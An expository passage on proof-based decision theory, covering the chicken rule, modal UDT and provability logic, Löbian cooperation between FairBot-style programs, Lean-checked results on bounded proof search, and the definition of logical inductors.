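For agents of this kind, the only search order that guarantees the best act in every world starts, for each act, from the highest possible payoff or from a symbol for infinity. A proof that the agent won't perform an act would then also prove that the act pays the maximum, which would lead the agent to perform it. Benson-Tilsen considers this a version of playing chicken, and concludes that such agents have no other safe strategy.

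Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unappealing, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule also doesn't work as well with probabilities. An agent that conditions on its acts, as in evidential decision theory, must give each act a probability above zero. If the agent threatens to perform any act it gives probability zero, this may guarantee the act only an infinitesimal probability.

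### Searching for the best outcome first

The version in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) has no separate chicken rule. It takes a list of outcomes ranked from best to worst and a list of policies.

```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
    for each policy p:
        if PA proves "agent() = p → world() = o": return p
return the first policy on the list
```

Any conditional the agent acts on comes true, as in Slepnev's first argument. A spurious conditional with a poor outcome does no harm, because the agent first looks for conditionals with better outcomes.

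Soares and Fallenstein apply the procedure to blackmail. A researcher who has the agent's original source code can plant a virus that will cost both of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher plants it only after predicting that the agent will pay. The algorithm first looks for a policy that provably loses nothing. Refusing to pay is such a policy, because the researcher's prediction depends on the same algorithm and the researcher would plant the virus only if the policy were to pay. The agent therefore refuses, and the blackmail never happens. A causal decision theorist who finds the virus already planted will pay, because paying is then cheaper than refusing.

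The procedure has no step that locates the agent within the world. If the researcher's prediction involves a disguised copy of the agent, the proof has to establish this, but nobody has to label the copy in advance. Soares and Fallenstein present this as an advantage over causal graphs and over graphs that show which processes compute the same function, because someone must draw both kinds of graph.

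They also describe cases where the procedure gives bad results. In a game of Slepnev's, a person and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The person knows that the agent is a powerful predictor, so writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, so its skill at prediction leaves it with $1 and the person with $9.

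The algorithm fails in a more basic way when it evaluates some other program. Suppose a program can return High, Medium or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and its code is just "return Low". PA proves that the program does not return Medium, so PA also proves that if it returns Medium, the outcome is 3, and proves the same for any other value. The algorithm may then report that Medium was the program's best option. The argument that kept the agent safe relied on the agent acting on what it proved, but here it only evaluates another program. In philosophers' terms, Soares and Fallenstein have a decision procedure that an agent can apply to itself, but not a criterion of rightness for the acts of others.

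### A logic for calculating what the agents do

Nobody can run an agent that needs a halting oracle, but logicians have a way to calculate what many such agents would do. Provability logic (GL) is a small formal language with letters that stand for sentences, the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if", a symbol ⊥ for a contradiction, and the box. Besides ordinary propositional logic, it has two axioms and a rule:

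- □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- □(□A → A) → □A, which is Löb's theorem in symbols.
- From a proof of A, infer □A.

Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL captures exactly what PA can prove about provability in general. Arbital's *Provability logic* states the theorem this way: GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves every arithmetical sentence that results from replacing the formula's letters with sentences and its boxes with "PA proves". Saitou and Noguchi have since verified the theorem with the proof checker Lean. An algorithm can decide whether GL proves any given formula, though none can decide which sentences of arithmetic are provable, because GL has no quantifiers ("every number" or "some number") outside the box.

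Agents that reason about themselves require one more result, the fixed-point theorem. Suppose that every occurrence of the letter p in a formula φ(p) lies inside a box. According to Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*, there is a formula H without letters such that

GL proves ⊡(p ↔ φ(p)) ↔ ⊡(p ↔ H),

where ⊡X abbreviates "X and □X". A self-referential definition of p therefore has a solution that does not refer to p, and all its solutions are equivalent. For example, the encyclopedia article *Provability Logic* takes a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, p ↔ ¬□p. The solution is ¬□⊥, which expresses that PA is consistent. There are algorithms for finding H.

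Fallenstein's *From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to translate an agent and its world into this language. In Newcomb's problem, let A mean "the agent takes one box" and U mean "the world returns $1,000,000". The world program makes U equivalent to A. Suppose the agent takes one box if PA proves that doing so yields the million. Otherwise it checks whether PA proves that taking both yields the million, and takes both whatever the result. Then A is equivalent to □(A → U), and since U is equivalent to A, this becomes A ↔ □(A → A). PA proves "A → A" because it is a logical truth, so A is true and the agent takes one box. The calculation requires no oracle and no search through proofs.

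Harder cases can be worked out in stages, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each stage, □X counts as true if X is true at every earlier stage. Stage 0 has no earlier stages, so every boxed formula is true there, including □⊥. GL proves a formula without letters if the formula is true at every stage, and the formula is true of the actual numbers if it is true from some stage on. This works because GL is complete for finite models of a certain kind, a fact that *Provability Models* (2025) uses. The formula ¬□⊥ is false at stage 0 and true from stage 1 on, so it is true but not provable, as Gödel's theorem requires.

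*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses a pair of programs to show what can be learned from the stages. Act 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and act 2 pays 5. The agent takes act 1 if PA proves that act 1 pays 10, and otherwise takes act 2.

| Stage | PA is consistent | PA proves "act 1 → 10" | Act | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
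| 0 | false | true | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | true | false | 2 | 5 |
| 2 and later | true | false | 2 | 5 |

The agent takes act 2 and gets 5. Since PA is consistent, act 1 looks like the better choice. Yet PA proves that if the agent takes act 1 it gets 0, because the agent takes act 1 only at stage 0, where PA counts as inconsistent. Comparing the lengths of proofs would not help, because PA has no proof of the sensible conditional, on which act 1 does better. The post presents the case as a counterexample to a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant about how to recognize genuine logical counterfactuals.

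### The optimality theorem for modal UDT

Modal UDT is the best-outcome-first procedure written as formulas of GL. Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Soares had proved an optimality result for a version of UDT with a limit on proof length. Fallenstein then adapted it to GL, proving that modal UDT does as well as possible under these conditions:

- The acts and outcomes are finite in number, and formulas of GL describe both the agent and the world.
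- In the agent's formulas, every mention of the world is inside a box. The agent can prove things about the world but can't run it.
- The problem is provably extensional, meaning that GL proves that any two agents who take the same act get the same outcome.
- The agent searches for proofs in PA plus an additional axiom, which must be true and may differ from problem to problem.

The theorem is that for every such problem there is an axiom with which modal UDT gets the best outcome that any agent described in GL could get.

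The proof uses an axiom that lists the outcome of each act. In the example with acts paying 10 and 5, adding the axiom that PA is consistent is enough. The agent can then prove that act 1 pays 10, and takes it. In general, the axiom lets the agent prove that the best act leads to the best attainable outcome. The agent cannot first find a proof that some act leads to a better outcome, because it would then take that act and get an outcome better than the best attainable one, which is a contradiction.

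Fallenstein strengthens the theorem in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, showing that modal UDT does at least as well as a rival theory on any provably extensional problem if modal UDT's axioms prove which act the rival takes and what the rival gets. A comment there adds that one need not tailor an axiom to each problem, since it suffices to add ¬□□…□⊥ with enough boxes, a strong form of the claim that PA is consistent.

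The number of boxes needed still depends on the problem, so no single version of modal UDT is best on every problem. For any theory T that GL can describe, there is an "evil" problem that calculates what T would do in that same problem. It gives the second-best outcome to every agent that acts as T does, and the best outcome to every agent that acts differently. The problem is extensional because the outcome depends only on the agent's act. T therefore does worse than a program that always performs one of the other acts. A version of modal UDT with stronger axioms can get the best outcome in T's evil problem, but it has an evil problem of its own.

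Whether this is a defect in T depends on what we compare it with. The theorem compares T with a *different agent*, as *Third-person counterfactuals* points out. But T itself would not have done better by acting differently in its evil problem, because the calculation of what T does would have changed as well. Philosophers who evaluate an act usually compare it with the same agent's other options, so they could accept the theorem and still ask why it should matter to them.

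The extensionality condition excludes many worlds that contain predictors, sometimes including Newcomb's problem. The predictor in `world()` runs the agent. Suppose instead that the predictor fills the opaque box if and only if PA proves that the agent will take one box. Suppose also that modal UDT has no additional axiom, tests one-boxing before two-boxing, and one-boxes if it proves nothing. The stages give the following result.

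| Stage | Act | PA proves one-boxing | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One box | true | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | Both boxes | true | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | Both boxes | false | $1,000 |
| 3 | One box | false | $0 |
| 4 and later | One box, by default | false | $0 |

By stage 4, each act has led to two different payoffs at earlier stages, so no conditional about either act is provable. The agent takes one box by default but gets nothing, because PA can't prove that it will take one box. A program whose entire code is "take one box" gets $1,000,000 for the same act. Yudkowsky and Soares allowed the predictor to use any method, but the choice of method can change this agent's payoff by $1,000,000.

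Changing the theory does not solve the general problem. Suppose one world rewards an agent if PA proves that it takes act a, and another rewards it if PA proves that it doesn't. At stage 0 every boxed formula is true, so any theory that mentions the world only inside boxes takes the same act in both worlds at that stage. PA therefore cannot prove that the theory takes a in the first world and avoids it in the second, so no such theory wins both rewards. A fixed program can win either one. *PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* reports a related failure for a variant that uses stronger axioms in later searches. In worlds where a stronger system than PA predicts the variant's act, an agent that always takes the same act can outperform the variant.

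*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) shows that other programs use Löb's theorem to cooperate with each other. Some of these programs work with bounded proof searches. When critics call functional decision theory underspecified, its defenders also cite modal UDT.

### How much the code settles

These agents meet the standard of computation better than any of the philosophical theories. Given the formulas for the agent and the world, two people who follow the rules of GL must get the same act, and a machine can do the calculation. Savage, Jeffrey and Joyce offer no comparable procedure. But this precision doesn't extend to writing the world program, and for Newcomb's problem that step decides the answer.

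`world()` calls `agent()` to make the forecast, so the forecast varies with the act in every proof. A causal decision theorist could object that the forecast has already been made, and replace the first line of the program with `forecast = ONE` or `forecast = BOTH`, whichever the predictor wrote down. The agent would then prove that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, and would take both. The two programs correspond to different readings of the story, as Savage's two tables did. The agent-foundations researcher can reply that a program with a fixed forecast leaves out how the predictor came to be right. That is a good reason to prefer the first program, but it is an argument about modeling that a proof search does not provide.

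With the 99% predictor, the programmer must also decide what `world()` returns, because a proof-based agent looks for a definite number. `world()` could return the average payoff, which is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. That choice builds in the assumption that the predictor is equally accurate whichever act the agent takes.

To get an answer to Newcomb's problem from a proof-based agent, someone has to supply:

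- a complete world program, including the predictor's method, with the payoffs and any averaging over chance already written in;
- the source code of the agent and a list of its possible acts, both available to the agent;
- a proof system that proves only truths, and either a limit on proof length or an oracle that no one can build;
- a protection against spurious proofs, such as the chicken rule or a search that starts with the best outcome;
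- the decision to treat a provable "→" as an answer to "what would happen if".

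## Programs that read each other's code, and machine-checked proofs about them

A proof-based agent may meet another program that is searching for proofs about it. Researchers usually study this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing what the other will do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses these payoffs, with the row player's first.

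| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives each player 1 more whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. For the row player, the payoffs have the structure of Newcomb's problem. The other player's cooperation is worth 2 to her, like the million in the opaque box, and defecting adds 1, like the thousand in the clear box. An ordinary opponent can't predict what she will do, but a program that reads her program's code might.

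### Program equilibrium

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied this version of the game in 2004, in which each player submits a program that reads the other's source code before it returns C or D. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own program. This is the usual game-theoretic equilibrium, applied to the choice of a program instead of the choice between C and D.

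Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, character for character, and otherwise defects. Agent-foundations researchers call it CliqueBot. Two copies cooperate, so each player gets 2. A player who submits any other program gets at most 1, because CliqueBot defects against it, so the pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium. In the ordinary game, the only equilibrium is mutual defection.

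But two versions of CliqueBot defect against each other if one has an added comment or is written in another programming language. A program could instead run the opponent's code to see what it does, but two programs that both did this would run each other forever. Levine describes a fix in which each program has a small probability of acting without running the other, so the chain of simulations eventually ends.

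### Two FairBots

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* replaces the comparison of code with a search for a proof.

```
def FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(FairBot) = C": return C
    return D
```

Since PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. When two FairBots play each other, each finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. This is less obvious, because each search seems to depend on the other succeeding first. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates".

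1. PA proves □A → B, because the second FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the first one does.
2. PA proves □B → A, for the same reason.
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each half, so PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. From lines 1 to 3, PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B", so both FairBots find their proofs and cooperate.

Slepnev first proved this result in an unpublished draft. The proof does not require the two programs to have the same code, so it also works for FairBots written in different programming languages. They can even use incompatible proof systems, such as PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent and PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, because the proof needs only a shared core of theorems.

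Critch thinks this result challenges causal decision theory (CDT). If two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, neither answer affects the other, so a causal argument seems to favor printing D. Critch replies that no program can defect against a FairBot that cooperates with it, so printing D cannot lead to the better outcome that the argument relies on.

I think a causal decision theorist can accept all of the mathematics. A player who chooses which program to submit influences her opponent, because the opponent reads the code. If she expects to meet FairBot, causal decision theory therefore tells her to submit a program that provably cooperates with it. Program equilibrium is a condition on the choice of programs, and it is a separate question whether the running program's act of printing C is rational.

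### PrudentBot, stage by stage

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always returns C, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. *Robust Cooperation* defends defecting in this case with the example of someone who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put him in the hospital, but it won't. Formally, he is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with an opponent that always cooperates, yet nobody would think he should cooperate in return by going out and infecting his friends.

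PrudentBot adds a second test, which uses DefectBot, a program that always returns D.

```
def PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(PrudentBot) = C"
       and PA+1 proves "opponent(DefectBot) = D": return C
    return D
```

PA+1 is PA with the additional axiom that PA is consistent. To cooperate with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot, a program needs some test involving a third program. Suppose its rule depends only on what PA can prove about the opponent's response to the program itself. If PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. PA can also prove that CooperateBot cooperates, so the program must treat both opponents alike. DefectBot can serve as the third program because FairBot defects against it and CooperateBot cooperates with it.

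The stages used earlier for provability logic (GL) show how PrudentBot and FairBot treat each other. Let d mean that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, f that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot, and p that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot. The programs then translate as follows:

- d ↔ □⊥, because PA could prove that DefectBot cooperates only if PA were inconsistent.
- f ↔ □p.
- p ↔ □f and □(¬□⊥ → ¬d), where the second box expresses that PA+1 proves ¬d.

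The last two columns replace PA+1 with plain PA in PrudentBot's second test.

| Stage | d | p | f | p with plain PA | f with plain PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | true | false | true |
| 2 and later | false | true | true | false | false |

At stage 0 every boxed formula is true, so all the entries are true. At stage 1, p requires two formulas to have been true at stage 0. The first, f, was true. The second, "if PA is consistent, FairBot defects against DefectBot", was also true, because PA counts as inconsistent at stage 0. The same holds at every later stage, so PA proves both f and p, and the two programs cooperate.

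With plain PA, the second test becomes □¬d, which is false from stage 1 on because d is true at stage 0. PrudentBot therefore defects from stage 1, and FairBot defects from stage 2. FairBot defects against DefectBot because its search for a proof fails. PA cannot prove that this search fails, because doing so would prove PA's own consistency.

No program, PrudentBot included, is the best against every opponent. *Robust Cooperation* describes TrollBot, which cooperates with a program exactly when PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. TrollBot therefore rewards cooperation with DefectBot, which PrudentBot avoids.

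### Limiting the length of proofs

Nobody can run these programs, because they search through infinitely many proofs. *Robust Cooperation* stated in 2014 that its theorems would also hold for programs with limited searches, given "the right parameters", but did not work out the details. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) found it unclear whether existing results in logic were enough to build limited-search versions of all these programs.

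DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length. It cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate. Its mirror image, CupodBot(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will defect.

The length limit k on proofs can determine what a program does even against the simplest opponent. CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot because no proof that DefectBot defects fits in ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, CupodBot finds such a proof and defects. A description of CupodBot that omits k therefore leaves its choice against DefectBot undetermined.

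Löb's theorem cannot show that two DupocBots cooperate, since the proof it guarantees might be longer than k. Critch proved a version that keeps track of length. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a sentence about the number k. In its simplest form, the theorem is that

if the system proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k, then there is a threshold K such that the system proves p(k) for all k > K.

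The proof follows the proof of Löb's theorem and counts the characters that each step adds:

- Combining a proof of φ → ψ with a proof of φ adds a fixed number of characters.
- Applying a general proof to a particular k adds about log k characters, because the system writes numbers in binary.
- Proving that φ has a proof of length m takes at most E(m) characters, where the function E depends on the proof system.

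The self-referential sentence L(k) is now equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". Critch chooses a function g that grows faster than log k but slowly enough that all the added characters fit within k whenever k is above the threshold K.

For two DupocBots, let p(k) be the statement "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, DupocBot(k) finds it and cooperates, so the condition of the theorem holds. The two programs therefore cooperate whenever k is above the threshold. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty about this case, and around 95% predicted that the programs would defect. By the same theorem, two CupodBots defect against each other when k is large, although CupodBot's rule sounds friendlier.

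Critch proves that a threshold exists but doesn't calculate it, so a programmer who wants two DupocBots to cooperate doesn't know what k to give them. The choice matters because the time needed to try every string grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that the programs would finish almost at once if the correct proof came first in the search order, but someone would need to have written that proof already. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem. Part of the problem is to show that the proof system can itself verify that the limit outgrows the added characters, which Critch's theorem requires.

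### Fixing the proof system

Critch and colleagues assumed an unspecified extension of PA that met a list of efficiency conditions. The choice of system can matter when proof length is limited, since a proof that fits within k characters in one notation may not fit in another. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) fixes a particular system, S. Its language is the language of arithmetic plus two constants, one for each act. Its axioms are those of PA plus one stating that one of the constants is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

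The system S settles what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Critch and colleagues had conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. They considered an argument from symmetry but rejected it, because the two programs are not perfect mirror images if C and D stay as they are inside the proof checker. Duclaux and colleagues designed S so that the argument works:

1. Take any proof in S and exchange the two constants throughout. The result is also a proof, with the same length, because the axioms treat the constants alike.
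2. Exchanging C and D in DupocBot's code, including in the sentence it tries to prove, produces CupodBot.
3. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects. Exchanging the acts turns either sentence into the other, so both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeed, DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. This is impossible, because DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.
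5. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds for every k. Step 3 required care because sentences of arithmetic refer to programs by number, and exchanging the constants leaves an ordinary numeral unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore name each program with an expression containing the two constants, so that the exchange turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's.

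The proof covers only the proof system S. In a system that coded cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, swapping the two acts might change the length of a proof or make an axiom false. Restricting the result to S is a reasonable way to get an answer, since the original question did not specify a proof system.

### An exercise with the wrong answer

Duclaux and colleagues also refute the claim that DIMCID and CooperateBot both cooperate, which Critch and colleagues had published as an easy example. DIMCID is a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. The claim looks right because CooperateBot never defects.

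But the sentence that DIMCID tries to prove is also true if DIMCID defects, because the sentence's "if" part is then false. A few more symbols would therefore turn a proof that DIMCID defects into a proof of that sentence, which would make DIMCID defect. S can verify this reasoning, so the bounded version of Löb's theorem applies. For large enough k, DIMCID defects against every program, including CooperateBot.

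The mistake has the same source as the five-and-ten problem. Critch and colleagues knew about such self-fulfilling proofs and used one in the same article to show that two copies of DIMCID defect against each other. Even so, they missed this case, which I think is a good argument for having a machine check the proofs.

### Checking the proofs in Lean

Duclaux and colleagues wrote their definitions and proofs in Lean, whose central program, the kernel, accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from Lean's rules. They used a Lean library of mathematical logic by Saitou and Noguchi and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The researchers designed the definitions and the theorem statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. The kernel checks every proof, so readers don't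 have to trust the agents.

About 96,000 of the lines concern the function E in Critch's theorem. Critch had argued that E should be roughly proportional to the length of the original proof in practical systems, and Critch and colleagues assumed that it was. Duclaux and colleagues prove that E is bounded by a polynomial of degree 16 in S, which is weaker but still enough for the theorem. The proof that two DupocBots cooperate in S therefore needs no unproved assumption about efficiency.

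Berns had already mechanized the programs of *Robust Cooperation* in Lean, also in 2026. Duclaux and colleagues explain that Berns's work uses unlimited proof searches, so it doesn't deal with proof length. Their own results cover limited searches. Because the search is still too slow to run in practice, they determine what the programs do by proving theorems about them.

### What remains open about proof length

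Twelve programs form 78 possible pairs, counting each program paired with a copy of itself. Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcome of 69 pairs for large k. For the other nine, they prove only that the outcome depends on whether certain proofs fit within the limit.

One of these pairs is DupocBot and CupodTrollBot, which looks for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Its search fails against DupocBot, so it cooperates. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot will cooperate, which requires proving that CupodTrollBot's search, which has the same limit, fails.

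Such a proof does not always fit within the limit. Suppose it did, so that whenever a search with limit k failed, S could prove in at most k symbols what the program does next. Take a program that returns C if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that it returns D, and otherwise returns D. It cannot find such a proof, because it would then return C, and S would have proved something false. Its search therefore fails, and it returns D. By the supposition, S can prove this in at most k symbols, so the search should have succeeded, which is a contradiction.

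This argument leaves open whether DupocBot's particular proof fits within k. Duclaux and colleagues connect that question to one about the length of consistency proofs. For each number n, S can prove by a finite check that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that such a proof needs at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than zero. Nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough. If DupocBot's proof fits within k, then both programs cooperate, and about n symbols are enough for n close to k. If the proof doesn't fit, DupocBot defects.

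PrudentBot has the same difficulty. The unlimited version can use PA+1 to prove that FairBot's search fails, but Duclaux and colleagues note that a limited program can only raise its limit, not move to a stronger system. They built a limited PrudentBot, which answers Critch and colleagues' question about whether one exists. It defects against CooperateBot, as it should. However, its two searches have the same limit, and whether it cooperates with DupocBot, or even with a copy of itself, depends on proofs of the same unsettled kind. A larger limit on the second search might restore cooperation, so the 2014 claim about the right parameters may still be true.

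### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in Lean

Philosophical decision theory also has machine-checked proofs. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li 2025) uses Lean to prove the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which derives expected utility from preferences among lotteries whose probabilities are given. Li argues that a proof checker removes hidden assumptions and forces precision about boundary cases. The paper is a useful test of that argument because one of its axioms goes wrong at a boundary.

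Li's continuity axiom applies to any lotteries p, q and r such that p is at least as good as q, q is at least as good as r, and p is better than r. It requires that some gamble between p and r be better than q, and that another be worse. Suppose someone prefers a vacation in Paris to one in a remote village. If p and q are both the Paris vacation and r is the village one, the axiom requires a gamble between Paris and the village that she prefers to Paris for certain. But Li's independence axiom implies that she prefers Paris for certain to every such gamble.

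Only people who are indifferent among all lotteries can satisfy both axioms. The existence theorem in the May 2025 version therefore covers only these people, and a utility of 0 for every outcome represents their preferences. Lean accepts the proof because the theorem follows from its axioms. The usual repair is to apply the continuity axiom only when q is strictly worse than p and strictly better than r.

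Lean also accepts, without proof, any statement that a user declares as an axiom. Li's text lists among its proved results the claim that reward models, which AI developers train on people's choices, have complete and transitive preferences under certain conditions. However, the printed code declares that claim as an axiom.

Duclaux and colleagues avoid this second problem by adding no axioms, and they list the ten definitions on which all their results rest so that readers can inspect them. Still, someone who accepts these definitions learns only which act each program returns. The programs don't refer to payoffs, so DupocBot would cooperate with its copy even if both players preferred mutual defection. The theorem that it cooperates therefore can't show that cooperating is rational.

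Even with the axioms stated correctly, a machine-checked proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would leave open whether rational preferences must satisfy them. Someone with the usual preferences in Allais's lotteries, which violate the independence axiom, could accept the proof and still reject the axiom. Similarly, the proof-based agent gives different answers to Newcomb's problem depending on how the forecast is written into the world program. Lean could verify the answer for each version without showing which version represents the problem correctly.

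To get an answer to Newcomb's problem from a machine-checked theorem, someone has to supply:

- everything that a proof-based agent needs, from the world program to the limit on proof length, if the theorem is about such an agent;
- axioms that someone with actual preferences could satisfy, if the theorem is about preferences;
- an argument that the act named in the theorem is the rational one.

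## Logical inductors: probabilities for unproved mathematical statements

A program that decides by searching for proofs doesn't use other evidence when its search fails. DupocBot, for instance, defects against any opponent whose cooperation it can't prove within its limit, even if every similar opponent has cooperated. Levine suggests that, before any proof is available, an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need graded confidence about what that program will do. Probabilities are the usual way to represent graded confidence, but standard probability theory requires certainty about what a known program will return.

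### Logical omniscience

If A implies B, the laws of probability require B to be at least as probable as A. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply this rule to the 87,653rd digit of π. Suppose the digit is a 7. The axioms of mathematics alone imply that it is, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it too. An agent who obeys the rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, whether or not anyone has calculated it. The assumption that an agent is certain of every logical and mathematical truth is called logical omniscience. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) credits the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka with identifying the problem in the logic of knowledge in 1962, and the statistician I. J. Good had recognized it for probabilities in 1950.

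Someone watching a computer might not know what it will print because a coin toss she didn't see determined its input. Or she might know the input and the program but not have had time to work out the result. More thinking would resolve this second kind of doubt, without any new observation. The person in Savage's theory can have only the first kind.

Logical omniscience is uncomputable as well as unrealistic. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no program can compute probabilities for the sentences of arithmetic that obey the usual laws and give every theorem of PA probability 1. If such a program existed, another program could use it to go through the sentences in order, accepting either each sentence or its negation so that the joint probability of everything accepted stays above zero. At least one of the two choices always works, and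 the program can find one by calculating both joint probabilities more and more precisely until one is clearly positive. It would then decide every sentence of arithmetic without ever contradicting PA, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

A program can at best produce estimates that converge on such probabilities, without ever indicating how close they are. Mercier and colleagues think this is useless to finite reasoners, because a slightly wrong estimate is no better for them than a very wrong one.

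Philosophers had already tried to allow for doubt about logic. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed that B must be at least as probable as A only once the agent has worked out that A implies B. A sentence counts as possible for her until she has ruled it out, even if it is contradictory. This permits her doubt about the digit, but as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, it doesn't specify what credence she should have before she finds a proof.

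In 1983, Daniel Garber tried to explain how Einstein's theory of gravity could gain support from an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers already knew about. He proposed that the support came from learning that the theory implies the oddity. He treated "A implies B" as a sentence that an agent can doubt, and required an agent who is certain of both A and "A implies B" to be certain of B. His agent must still be certain of every truth of propositional logic, including formulas too long for anyone to check.

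In 2004 Haim Gaifman restricted credences to a limited set of sentences and required them to meet only the coherence constraints that follow from a limited set of inferences. The agent then has no single probability function for the whole language, and someone has to choose which sentences to include.

### Sentences as shares

Garrabrant and colleagues took a different approach. They accept that a reasoner's credences will be incoherent on any given day, and ask whether anyone could profit from the incoherence forever. Their definition has three parts:

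- A market is a program that gives each sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1 on each day n. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a credence of 0.3.
- A deductive process is a growing list of proved sentences, written Dₙ for day n. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.
- A trader is a program that issues an order each day to buy and sell shares, depending on the prices so far. The size of each order must vary continuously with the prices. An efficient trader is one whose computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

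Garrabrant and colleagues need to value a trader's holdings before anyone knows which sentences are true, so they use all the worlds that the list has not yet excluded. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, following the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A world is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true. A trader's plausible net worth on day n is the cash it has gained or spent plus the value of its shares in some plausible world.

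A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, over all days and all plausible worlds, is bounded below but not above. A market is a **logical inductor** over a deductive process if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The theorem appears on the list of proved statements on day 10.

| Day | Shares held | Total paid | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
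|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | $4.50 |
| 10 | 10 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $500.00 | $500.00 | $500.00 |

The trader never risks more than $4.50 and its gains grow without limit, so this market is not a logical inductor. If PA could neither prove nor refute the sentence, the lowest figure would fall by 50 cents a day forever, so the trader would not exploit the market.

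A trader can also profit from sentences that the list never settles. Suppose that PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, and that a share in φ costs 20 cents and a share in ψ costs 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, they are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, so the trader doesn't need an opinion about which sentence is true.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

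Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process by describing one. On each day it goes through these steps:

1. It simulates the first n traders on a list that contains every efficient trader. To make such a list, it pairs every program with every possible time limit and cuts the program off when its time runs out.
2. For each trader and each whole number b, it makes a version of the trader with a budget of b dollars. This version shrinks its orders so that it can't lose more than b in any plausible world.
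3. It combines all these versions into one firm, giving trader number k with budget b a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. The firm's total losses can then never exceed $2. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the firm would too, because it holds a fixed fraction of that trader's position.
4. It looks for prices at which the firm's order for the day gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world, and announces those prices.

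Over all days, the firm gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is $1. The firm therefore doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

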